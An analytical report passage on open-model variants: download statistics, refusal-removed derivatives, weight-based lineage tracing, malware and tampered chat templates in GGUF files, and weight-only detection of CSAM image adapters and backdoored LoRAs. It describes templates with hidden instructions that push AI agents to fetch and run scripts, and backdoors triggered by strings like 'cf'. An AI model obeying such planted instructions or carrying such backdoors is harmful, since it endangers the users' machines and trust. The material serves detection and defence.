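Download counts can also understate the number of users. A company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, or a user may pass the files on to friends. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face counts downloads for a whole repository, so a page offering several quantized versions has one figure for all of them, and that someone who rents a new cloud machine each day may download the same model each time. A download count therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of users. It is more useful for roughly ranking models of a similar type and age.

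Downloads are concentrated in a very small share of repositories, which matters for deciding what to test. According to The AI Wire, 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total.

The exact numbers are less reliable. If 85.6% of 2.96 million models have fewer than 200 downloads, only about 426,000 have 200 or more, yet Longpre and colleagues had found 851,000 a year earlier. A model's lifetime download total can't fall, so unless people deleted hundreds of thousands of these models, the two sources must be counting differently. Hugging Face also reports that the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for their sample of 2,875 models, each of which was in the top 200 in at least one week, so Hugging Face seems to have misread their figure.

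### How soon variants follow a release

The Insider reports that the refusal-removal tool's developer told the *Financial Times* he had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, the fastest reported case. He has an interest in making the tool look fast, but his claim is plausible because the process can take as little as a few minutes, according to WXXI News.

Sokhansanj's monthly figures show the same thing on a larger scale. Uploads of refusal-removed models accelerated after Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and again after releases from Mistral and others later that year. By mid-2025 growth had slowed, which Sokhansanj links to a shortage of notable new parent models. Monthly totals can't establish that a particular release caused uploads to accelerate, or show how many days later the acceleration began.

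Interest in a typical open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's spring report. But popular families keep growing for much longer. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families followed an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Qwen gained roughly 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. A host trying to catch the first variant of a new model with its refusals removed may have only hours, and a host that stopped looking after six weeks would miss much of a family like Qwen's.

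### What no inventory sees

These inventories include only public models that were still on Hugging Face when the list was made. Longpre and colleagues' five-year record therefore omits models that their owners had deleted or made private by then, even if they were widely downloaded. Researchers can avoid this gap by saving a new list regularly, but they can't reconstruct earlier lists that nobody saved.

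Horwitz and colleagues believe that companies and research laboratories hold many more models privately than public repositories contain. Many of these presumably never leave the organisation. Others may run inside products, where customers cannot tell which model they are using or what it came from.

People also publish variants outside Hugging Face. Sokhansanj names Civitai, GitHub and the Chinese hub ModelScope, but argues that they matter much less for language models, partly because the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope. That may be right about their size. Sokhansanj also sees no evidence that downloads are distributed differently on these hubs, but the census did not cover them, so this is weak support.

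Direct sharing leaves even less of a trace. Someone can send a model to a friend on a disk or through a file-sharing service, and no hub will record it. With automated refusal removal, people don't even need to share a variant, because they can download an official release and alter it at home in a few minutes. The hub then records only a download of the original model.

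## Establishing which parent a variant came from

When a model's page names no parent or the wrong one, testers can usually identify the parent from the weights. They can then compare the variant with its parent. If someone finds a fault in one member of the family, they also know which other models may share it.

### Why descent shows in the weights

Training a model from scratch starts with random weights, and the final weights depend heavily on them, so two developers can train the same design on the same data and end up with weights that have almost nothing in common. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's finished weights and changes most of them only slightly, because the model already does most of what its new maker wants.

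Fine-tuning also mostly preserves the order of the weights, as Horwitz and colleagues point out, so a weight at a given position in the fine-tuned model corresponds to the weight at the same position in its parent. Independent training runs arrive at different orders, because the neurons in a layer can be in any order without affecting the output.

This makes it possible to compare two models number by number. If u and v are lists of weights from the same positions in each, their cosine similarity is

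cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

The cosine similarity of two lists of weights is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other and about 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a parent has the weights (4, −2, 1, 3), its fine-tune has (4.1, −1.9, 1.1, 2.9), and a third model has (1, 3, −4, 2). For the parent and the fine-tune, the cosine is 30 / (√30 × √30.04), or 0.999. For the parent and the third model, the products 4, −6, −4 and 6 add up to zero, so the cosine is 0. With only four weights, an unrelated model could easily score higher by chance, but chance scores shrink roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of weights. For half a million random weights, they are about 0.001.

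Real models show nearly the same contrast. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 with the original and measured a score of 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Unrelated models can score higher than that. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) measured 0.089 between Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, an independent imitation of Meta's original Llama, and 0.158 between Llama 3 and Mistral. A score therefore means little without a background, which is the range of scores among models known to be unrelated.

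The method needs a full set of weights. An unmerged adapter contains only changes to the parent's weights, so its configuration file is better evidence because it normally names the parent.

### How modelDNA identifies a parent

Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA, a free tool released in July 2026, makes this comparison without downloading whole models. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes. Its files begin with headers listing the name, shape and location of every weight matrix, and Hugging Face lets a program request any part of a file. modelDNA reads the headers to find the parts it needs, then downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes. This takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection and requires no specialised hardware.

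The samples must come from the same positions in every model. Developers name their matrices differently, so the tool translates each name into a standard role, such as the query matrix in an attention layer. It then uses the role, the layer number and a fixed seed to calculate the positions of 32 blocks of 16,384 weights, or 524,288 weights in all. The positions look random, but they are the same for any two matrices with the same role, layer and shape. For quantized copies in the GGUF format, the tool converts the sampled blocks back to ordinary numbers and reverses a reordering that the usual conversion software introduces.

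These samples, with some small lists that the tool reads in full, make up the model's weight fingerprint. It takes up about 1.5 megabytes and supplies four signals:

| Signal | What the tool compares | Changes it usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| Spread curves | How widely the weights vary in each layer (their standard deviation) | Fine-tuning and continued pretraining |
| Scaling vectors | Short lists of multipliers and offsets used between the large matrices | Heavy further training |
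| Weight cosine | The sampled weights themselves | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| Singular values | How strongly each matrix stretches its input in different directions | Rearranging the neurons |

The tool compares the fingerprint with those of 37 original releases, which it stores in a 57-megabyte database. A logistic regression uses the four signals to estimate the probability that the variant descends from each release. If the tool cannot calculate a signal, it uses that signal's average value for unrelated models instead, which lowers the probability.

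The tool reports a match when the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports only that the models may belong to the same family. It also reports a tie when two related candidates score within 0.03 of each other, as can happen with Mistral-7B-v0.1 and v0.3. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these cautious rules because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 variants whose publishers had documented the parent, 13 of which counted towards the score. The tool ranked the right parent first out of eight candidates for all 13. It produced no false positives among 107 hard negatives, which were pairs of models from different families. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.943 and the highest for a wrong pair was 0.660. At least one unrelated pair therefore fell in the range that the tool treats as suggestive, although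 the researchers write that no pair fell between 0.50 and 0.90.

Ranking the correct parent first is also easier than correctly describing its relationship to the variant. modelDNA could identify only the family of AlphaMonarch-7B, which descends from a series of merges. It labelled one light fine-tune of Llama 2 a quantized copy because the cosine similarity between the two was 0.9998. SOLAR-10.7B, one of the two variants left out of the score, was made by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and modelDNA found no match for it.

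The benchmark is too small to show that false positives are rare. Its 107 negative pairs are not independent, because the same models recur, but even if they were, a true error rate of nearly 3% could have produced no errors. Comparing 100,000 variants with 37 roots makes 3.7 million pairs, so an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 3,700 false matches. Bin Adil and Aamir plan to expand the benchmark to 300 pairs, which would still be far too few to detect a rate that low.

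Cisco has released a similar tool, the Model Provenance Kit, with fingerprints of about 150 base models. It misclassified four of 111 test pairs, all involving drastic changes such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. The score excludes the tokenizer, which splits text into units, because unrelated models often share one.

### Working out what went into a merge

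A merge has several parents, so finding the closest match gives at best part of the answer. Given a list of candidate parents, modelDNA can also estimate how much each one contributed.

Most merging methods calculate each weight as a weighted average of the parents' corresponding weights. Some start from a shared base model B and add a fraction λ of each fine-tune's changes, but this amounts to the same thing:

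B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B) = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)B + λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂

The shares on the right always add up to one. modelDNA samples the same positions in every model, so the equation also holds for the samples. If y is the merge's sample and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are the candidates' samples, then

y ≈ α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where the α's add up to one.

The obvious way to find the shares is least squares, which chooses the values that leave the smallest error. Without the condition that they add up to one, this works badly. The candidates are usually fine-tunes of the same base, with cosines above 0.99, and a little noise is enough to shift the credit from one nearly identical list to another. With the condition, α₀ must equal one minus the other shares. Writing β for those other shares and moving x₀ to the left gives

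y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)

If x₀ is the base model, the equation now involves only the changes each fine-tune made to it. Changes from separate training runs usually have little in common, so least squares can separate them.

For example, suppose the base has the weights (5, −3, 2) and its two fine-tunes have (5.2, −3, 2.1) and (5, −2.8, 1.9). The fine-tunes' cosine is 0.9998. Someone merges them in the proportions 60 to 40, which gives (5.12, −2.92, 2.02). Subtracting the base leaves

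x₁ − x₀ = (0.2, 0, 0.1)

x₂ − x₀ = (0, 0.2, −0.1)

y − x₀ = (0.12, 0.08, 0.02)

The first position gives 0.12 = 0.2β₁, so β₁ is 0.6. The second gives 0.08 = 0.2β₂, so β₂ is 0.4. The third confirms both values, since 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. The base's share is 1 − 0.6 − 0.4, or zero.

Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method on merges with published recipes. The maker of Monarch-7B had combined three models in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. In NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, the proportions change from layer to layer, and the estimates for its attention layers had a correlation of 0.999 with the published curve.

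Adding a second candidate parent always improves the fit a little, so a good fit doesn't prove that a model is a merge. modelDNA measures how much of the error left by the best single parent disappears when it allows a mixture. For an ordinary fine-tune with an irrelevant second candidate, the figure is about 25%, so the tool requires at least 30% before it calls a model a merge. NeuralPipe reached 78%, but Monarch reached only 22%, and the tool labelled it ambiguous even though it had estimated the proportions almost exactly.

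The result also depends on the candidate list. When the list for AlphaMonarch omitted its true parent, the calculation gave a grandparent a share of 0.44, which would be wrong if read as a description of how the model was made.

### From a root to a family tree

Comparing every model with every other is impractical on a large hub. A set of n models contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 models and over four trillion for the 2.9 million on Hugging Face in July 2026. Checking each of those models against 37 roots would take only about 107 million comparisons. Most of the time would then go to reading the files. At two minutes per model, fingerprinting a million models would take one machine nearly four years, or 100 machines about two weeks.

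A database of roots can't identify a family whose root is missing from it. Bin Adil and Aamir left out four of their 41 chosen roots because the developers published them only in an older file format that the tool can't read. The database also can't identify a variant's immediate parent, only the original release. Finding the parent only requires comparing models within the family, which for Granite 3.1 and its known variants means 10,731 pairs.

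*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* presents a method called MoTHer for this second step. It averages the distance between two models' weights across layers. In a tree of 21 models, this average had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of parent–child links between the two models. For models made with LoRA, the method instead uses the rank of the difference between their weights, because this rank is at most r₁ + r₂ for two models with adapters of ranks r₁ and r₂.

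Distance cannot show which model is the parent, since it is the same in both directions. The researchers therefore also calculate each model's kurtosis, which measures how many extreme values its weights contain:

k = Σ E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

The sum is over the layers, w is a layer's weights, μ is their mean, and E is the average. The researchers found that kurtosis rises during general training and falls during specialised fine-tuning, so a fine-tune should have a lower value than its parent. An algorithm then chooses the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for any link that contradicts the kurtosis.

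The researchers tested MoTHer on image-recognition models, with 105 models in each main test set. It identified 94% of links correctly for full fine-tunes, 96% to 100% for LoRA models, and 83% for a mixture of the two. On a deeper tree of 121 models, accuracy fell to 79%. It also identified all but one link correctly among five versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but only after the researchers specified that these versions came from further general training, which reverses the kurtosis rule. Someone building a tree of models on a hub often wouldn't know which rule applied.

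Horwitz and colleagues later added rules based on patterns they saw on Hugging Face, such as upload times, duplicates and quantized copies. They still list merging and distillation among the unsolved problems.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only the probabilities each model assigns to chosen texts, not the model's weights. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's training examples, and the model's descendants inherit the increase. If a model assigns higher probabilities than a candidate does to one task's examples, and about the same probabilities to the other tasks' examples, the candidate is probably its parent. If the model's probabilities are higher on two tasks, the candidate is more likely to be its grandparent.

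Ogawa and colleagues' method picked the right parent 74% of the time across 25 small trees when it had the actual training examples. Random choice would be right about 17% of the time in a seven-model tree. But the researchers assume that they know the root and every fine-tuning task, that nobody has merged models, and that no generation is missing.

The last assumption is unrealistic for a public hub, where people delete models or never publish them. If the maker of one of Granite's two influential fine-tunes deleted it, the algorithm would still have to assign a parent to each of that model's children, and every available choice would be wrong. MoTHer has the same weakness because it assigns every model except the root a parent from the set. Both methods are safer for establishing which models are closely related than for naming a model's parent.

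A tree built from similarities in models' responses may not show which models inherited weights from which. *LLM DNA* (2025) describes such a tree and treats the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a line of descent that the tree recovered. It is doubtful that Llama 3 inherited weights from Llama 2. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 and found no sign that one came from the other.

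### Statistical tests and disguised models

Zhu and colleagues' tests give a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much resemblance between two models if their developers had trained them from separate random starting points. To get one, they make T copies of the first model, each with its neurons in a different random order, and compare every copy with the second model. If the models are unrelated, the first model's real order is no more special than a random one. The p-value is

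p = (1 + the number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

With 99 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. A faster test pairs each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other, then checks whether the pairs follow the original order. This test can produce far smaller p-values without any copies.

The researchers ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as the seven-billion-parameter Llama. The tests identified all 69 related pairs, including Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model trained on a further 750 billion tokens (units of text), more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. The faster test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral AI, descended from Llama 2.

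Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its internal structure without changing its output, which defeats both the plain cosine and these tests. Zhu and colleagues designed another test that matches up the neurons of the two models before comparing them. It still detected the relationship after they had retrained individual layers from scratch. Unlike the earlier tests, it doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed roughly as p-values should be. Unlike modelDNA, it can also compare models of different sizes, and it showed which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1-8B to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

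Thakur and Khoury avoid the need to line up the neurons. In each block of the network, one matrix leads into the hidden neurons and another leads out. Multiplying the two gives a matrix M that stays the same however the hidden neurons are arranged. Trained models tend to share one feature of M, a concentration of values along its diagonal, so Thakur and Khoury subtract it:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

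Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix. The remainder is the residual signature, and the lineage score is the average cosine between two models' signatures.

Thakur and Khoury compared Llama 2 with three of its descendants and seven unrelated models of the same design. The chat version and Vicuna, a fine-tune, scored above 0.99, while CodeLlama, which had much more further training, scored 0.336. None of the unrelated models scored above 0.0004. When they rearranged the neurons of other fine-tunes, plain cosine similarity fell by about 95%, but their score did not change.

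The gap is convincing, but seven unrelated models are too few for strong formal evidence, because the lowest possible p-value is 1/8. Like the independence tests, the score shows only that two models are related. Two fine-tunes of Llama 2 would match both it and each other, so an investigator still needs upload dates or other records to work out which came first.

### When only the output is available

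An investigator may be unable to examine a model's weights, for instance when a company offers the model only through an online service. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the suspect model and a candidate parent the same short random prompts and count how often both choose the same next token. They do the same with control models that are definitely not the suspect's ancestors. The candidate counts as the parent only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

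The evaluation covered more than 600 models from Hugging Face, all with four billion parameters or fewer. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the matches were correct, and the method found 80% to 90% of the true relationships. More prompts made the matches less reliable, because the test began to pick up slight similarities between unrelated models. For example, two medical models can agree often because both specialize in medicine. Controls from the same field reduce this problem, but with only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the matches were correct in the more varied of the two collections tested.

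At 90% to 95%, five to ten of every 100 accusations would be false. That is accurate enough for choosing models to investigate, but not for taking one down. The method did much better when the researchers tested one suspected parent instead of searching a list, with nearly all its matches correct.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found stronger evidence in the order of the training data. A model memorizes examples it saw late in training slightly better than those it saw early. If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model should not show the same pattern. The test therefore checks whether the suspect model assigns higher probabilities to the examples the parent saw later.

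The effect is tiny for any one example, but it adds up over many. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tunes of two model families, Pythia and OLMo, and obtained p-values of about one in 100 million or less for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also exposed a mistake in the documentation of one of the original models, a version of Pythia that its developer had apparently trained on a different dataset from the one listed.

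Only someone who knows the order of the training data can run this test, and few developers publish that order. A developer could still run the test privately, or disclose the order of one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others could check the result. *Stemma* (2026) describes a method that doesn't use the training data and needs only text from the suspect and the parent's full next-token scores. The method assumes that nobody has altered the suspect to evade the test.

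### Watermarks placed before release

The methods described so far rely on traces that training leaves by accident. A developer can instead add a watermark before release, either as a pattern in the weights or as an unusual response to a secret prompt. If the watermark turns up in another model, that is evidence that the model was derived from the developer's.

Ordinary modification can remove a watermark. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey in which no watermarking scheme reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning. The survey covered image classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about language models. However, Kuditipudi and colleagues cite other work in which fine-tuning a language model often destroyed the watermark in its text. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* that secret responses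 are fragile because fine-tuning changes how a model responds to its inputs, including the secret prompt.

A watermark also can't help with models that developers have already released without one. Weight fingerprints cover these older models and need no cooperation from the developer, so they are the better basis for monitoring a hub. A watermark might still add evidence where it survives.

### Distillation, false claims and the Pangu dispute

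Comparing weights cannot detect distillation into a new model, because the new model learns from its teacher's outputs but starts from its own random weights. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, distilled models scored about 0.002, the same as unrelated ones. That result is correct as a test of whether weights were copied, but a distilled model may still have learned its teacher's faults. Comparing outputs cannot reliably establish parentage either. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its descendant.

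People may also claim a parent-child relationship that does not exist. Shang and colleagues describe someone who takes credit for a successful model by presenting one of its more distant relatives as its parent. A test that detects only common ancestry would support the claim, because the two models are related.

Mistakes in identifying a variant's parent can be expensive. Nikolić and colleagues point out that a match may lead a company to sue, or to withdraw a product and retrain it from a different parent. If the match is false, those steps were unnecessary. If a true match is missed, the company may keep using a model with a known fault.

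The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE shows how hard it can be to establish a model's parent from a single similarity score. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group measured how widely the attention weights varied in each layer of the two models and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two curves. Unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the accusation, and the group's code and data disappeared from the internet.

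A correlation of 0.927 was a good reason to investigate, but it did not prove that Huawei had copied the model. Each curve has only one value per layer, so the comparison used far fewer numbers than a cosine over half a million weights. Similar designs and training methods might also produce similar curves. One of the tests that Zhu and colleagues had published five months earlier would have given stronger evidence either way.

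Bin Adil and Aamir write that people argued about the figure for days before anyone compared it with the range for unrelated models, and that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. They designed modelDNA with this dispute in mind. Anyone can repeat its comparisons, and its reports show the background range next to each score. The strongest wording the reports use for a match is that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" the suspected parent.

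## Screening every variant from its files

A variant of a trustworthy parent model may still carry a virus or a backdoor, and a weight fingerprint reveals neither. Running every upload to check would take a lot of hardware. But some faults leave traces in the files, and a program can look for those on an ordinary processor without running the model.

### Malware in and around the weights

A model's repository can include scripts as well as weights, and some weight files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. In March 2026, a repository posing as a Qwen2 model contained no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), it stayed online for three days and had 108 downloads. Hugging Face's scanners had either reported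 "No issue" or not yet run. The file size alone should have raised suspicion, since 10 kilobytes is far too small for a language model.

Two months later, the security company HiddenLayer described a bigger case in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Someone had copied the model card of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word and added a script that fetched password-stealing software for Windows. The page showed over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, though the attackers are suspected of inflating the number (The Hacker News, 2026). Investigators then found a similar script in six more repositories, several with names typical of quantized, merged or distilled variants. Such names are a sensible disguise because people are used to getting variants from unfamiliar accounts.

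In the widest published search, in November 2026, a security researcher named Düzgün scanned 3,273,389 public repositories on Hugging Face, of which 226,310 contained GGUF files, and found five malicious ones. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, explains how they worked. In the campaign Düzgün studied most closely, the attacker attached a Windows trojan to the end of the model file. Programs that run GGUF models stop reading where the weights end, so the model loaded and chatted normally.

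The attacker also needed someone to start the trojan, and used the chat template to prompt users to do so. A chat template is a set of formatting rules that turns a conversation into the text a model receives, and a GGUF file can contain one. Pillar Security, a company that tested such attacks on 18 models, found that an attacker can alter the template inside a legitimate file and re-upload it. The weights stay the same, so a weight fingerprint would still match the parent perfectly. In Düzgün's case, the altered template made the model open every reply with a command that would unpack and run the trojan. Chatting with the model did no harm unless the user ran the command.

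The other three repositories contained no trojan, but their templates had hidden instructions meant to make AI agents with terminal access download and run a script. Düzgün could not establish what the script contained.

A clean result can go out of date within days. 黃 (2026) reported in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, for the Hong Kong news site HK01, that the attacker behind the trojan rewrote the template on 26 November, after the uploads had attracted users. Before that change, nothing in the model's replies would have prompted anyone to run the trojan. Hugging Face had removed all five repositories by 29 November, when their downloads totalled 2,807. A scan result applies to one revision of a repository, so a host has to repeat the scan whenever a file changes and rescan old files when somebody discovers a new trick.

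This kind of check is easy to repeat. Düzgün's free tool, GGUF Radar, can inspect a repository without downloading the whole model, and can make a clean copy of an infected file that keeps the original weights. Switching to another format would only partly help. According to 黃, the safetensors format does not allow extra data at the end of a file, but models in that format still depend on a separate template that an attacker can alter.

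*Canary*, an audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, concentrated on the templates. Its software searched the template's code, without running it, for features such as invisible characters or instructions that take effect only when the user mentions a certain subject. It found 24 malicious templates. Twenty could run code on the user's computer if the loading program was vulnerable. The other four ran no code and only manipulated the model's replies, so an ordinary virus scanner would not detect them. One contained an instruction to insert a link without revealing the reason.

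The audit's rate is about one in 7,700 models, compared with one in 45,000 GGUF repositories for Düzgün's scan. The two counts used different definitions, and some of *Canary*'s finds may be experiments (the repository with the hidden link has "test" in its name). *Canary* reports no false positives, which is believable because 24 templates are few enough for a person to read, but nobody knows how many malicious templates the audit missed.

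### Reading an image adapter's subject from its weights

Other variants are harmful because of what their makers trained them to do, and their files contain no suspicious code. Some adapters make an image generator produce child sexual abuse material. A host cannot test a suspected adapter by generating images, since that may itself be a crime. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the UK AI Security Institute looked for a way to recognise such adapters from their weights alone.

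To check how much a host could learn from descriptions, they first collected the model cards and file metadata of 63,288 image adapters from one large platform. The amount of information in a file depended mostly on the software its maker had used. One training program, used for 21% of the adapters, recorded the settings, information about the training images and any trigger words. Another, used for 45%, recorded little beyond the parent model, the length of training and a single trigger word. Uploaders can also falsify all of this information.

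Among the 13,224 adapters with detailed records, only 22 combined a rare trigger word with training on ordinary images to keep the adapter's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent. That combination can hide a capability, but it also has innocent uses. An uploader trying to hide a capability would probably remove the record.

The researchers therefore turned to the weights. An adapter changes a weight matrix by ΔW = BA, and a standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits that change into a sum of simpler ones:

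ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term adds the direction u, with strength σ, to the matrix's output when the input resembles the pattern v. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, so u₁ is the direction in which the adapter changes the output most.

Suppose B is the column (3, 4) and A is the row (0, 1). Then ΔW has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 4), so it multiplies the first input by zero and the second by (3, 4). The strength σ₁ is the length of (3, 4), which is 5, and u₁ is (3, 4) scaled to length one, which is (0.6, 0.8). Doubling every number in ΔW raises σ₁ to 10 but leaves u₁ the same, so an uploader can't disguise an adapter just by rescaling it.

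For the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers took u₁ from 16 matrices and joined them into a list of 12,480 numbers. They trained simple classifiers to predict from this list what the adapter's training images showed. The calculation needs no graphics processor and produces no images.

The researchers could not lawfully train the classifiers on real examples, so they made 957 harmless adapters as substitutes, in seven categories: faces sorted by apparent age, animal genera, birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. The faces were synthetic, and their apparent age was the closest the researchers could legally get to the feature that matters.

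AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen member of a category a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. A classifier that guesses would score 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly would score 1. The average AUROC over the seven categories was 0.976, and the AUROC for distinguishing adapters trained on the faces of children, youths and adults was 0.993.

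The 0.976 probably overstates how well the classifier recognises subjects. Each category came mostly from its own dataset, so a classifier could score well by recognising the dataset. The researchers tested this with birds, which appeared in two datasets. A classifier trained on birds from one dataset and tested on birds from the other scored 0.77 or 0.85, depending on the direction, compared with 0.957 when trained on both. The weights do contain information about the subject, but the original score came partly from recognising the source of the pictures. This can't explain the age result, because all the faces came from one dataset. The researchers also tried the age classifier on 100 face adapters without age labels, and it made no confident guess about any of them. Without labels, that test can't show whether the classifier would judge age correctly in faces from another dataset.

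A host would also need the classifier not to flag the great majority of adapters, which have nothing to do with children. The researchers applied the age classifier to 627 adapters trained on birds, textures and other unrelated subjects. The classifier never assigned any age group a probability above 0.7, and its average top probability was 0.367, barely above the 0.333 expected from an even three-way guess.

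Hiding the subject behind a trigger word made it harder to detect. The classifier's average AUROC on 60 such adapters was 0.83, although it was 0.96 for the child category. (The study gives the chance level as 0.33, but guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.) When the researchers trained adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, the classifier began to favour "child" only once children made up about 55% of the images. To catch adapters trained on a smaller share of child images, a host would have to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

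Nobody has yet tested the method on a real harmful adapter. The law prohibits the combination of children and sexual content, but the classifier recognises only apparent age, so an adapter for illustrating children's books could set it off. Africa and colleagues also read only the part of the model that draws the image and did not test the text encoder, which interprets the prompt. This is a sizeable gap because about half of the adapters with detailed records had changed the text encoder as well. Each type of image generator also needs its own classifier.

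### Backdoors in language-model adapters

A check that uses only the weights would be especially valuable for language-model adapters, since a host does not know a backdoor's trigger. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced a classifier for this purpose and a dataset of clean and backdoored adapters to train it on.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use far fewer numbers. Their starting idea is that a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so it should put much of an adapter's strength into one direction. One of their statistics measures this directly:

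E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

An adapter with strengths 8, 1 and 1 has an E of 0.8, while one with strengths 4, 3 and 3 has an E of 0.4. The other four statistics are σ₁ itself, the overall size of the change, how evenly the strengths are spread (their entropy), and how many extreme values the change contains (its kurtosis). The researchers calculate all five for each of the four attention matrices in one layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter, and a logistic regression turns these into a score.

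The detector was tested on a separate benchmark for each of three models with two to three billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each benchmark had 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for training and calibrating the detector, and another 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters for the final test. The clean adapters covered tasks such as coding, arithmetic and answering questions. The backdoored ones responded to either the rare string "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and between 1% and 5% of their training examples were poisoned. The detector classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

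This is a good result on an easy test. By default, the adapters had the same rank and changed the same single layer, which was the layer the detector examined. The attackers used only two triggers and didn't try to avoid detection. Even zero false alarms on 150 clean adapters would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2%. A host would also need several hundred labelled adapters for every new model family, because a separate detector was calibrated for each.

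Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found that such results may not carry over to a larger model. One statistic, which measures how much the size of the change varies from one matrix to another, perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. It takes less than a second to calculate. On the seven-billion-parameter version of the same model, its AUROC fell to about 0.65, and the random starting point of the training run affected the statistic more than the backdoor did.

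Thresholds did not carry over between ranks either. Lelle set one that worked perfectly for adapters of rank 16, but it missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. A host can read the rank from the configuration file and use a different threshold for each rank, but then it needs clean examples at every rank.

The two studies also differ on which measurements best reveal a backdoor. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' benchmark, the overall size of the change was the weakest indicator on its own, with an average AUROC of about 0.6, while E reached 0.75 to 0.83. In Lelle's 1.5-billion-parameter experiment, the average size of the change reached 0.98, while measures of concentration in a few directions scored only 0.52 to 0.64. The set-ups differ a good deal, since Lelle's adapters changed every layer and all performed the same task. Most likely, each detector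 learned to recognize backdoors produced by one training recipe. *PEFTGuard* reports more encouraging results, with a classifier that works across ranks and kinds of attack it was not trained on, but it also used adapters made for research.

Public adapters are much messier. *Audit Before You Merge* examined 80 adapters found by searching for two parent models. Only six both named the intended parent and changed it more than trivially. Of the 62 that would load, 11 had almost no effect on the weights. The total size of the changes varied by a factor of 15 even among four sound adapters for the same Llama model. In Lelle's experiment, the highest clean value and the lowest backdoored value differed by 1%. The two studies measured size differently, but ordinary variation among adapters on a hub could easily hide a gap that small.

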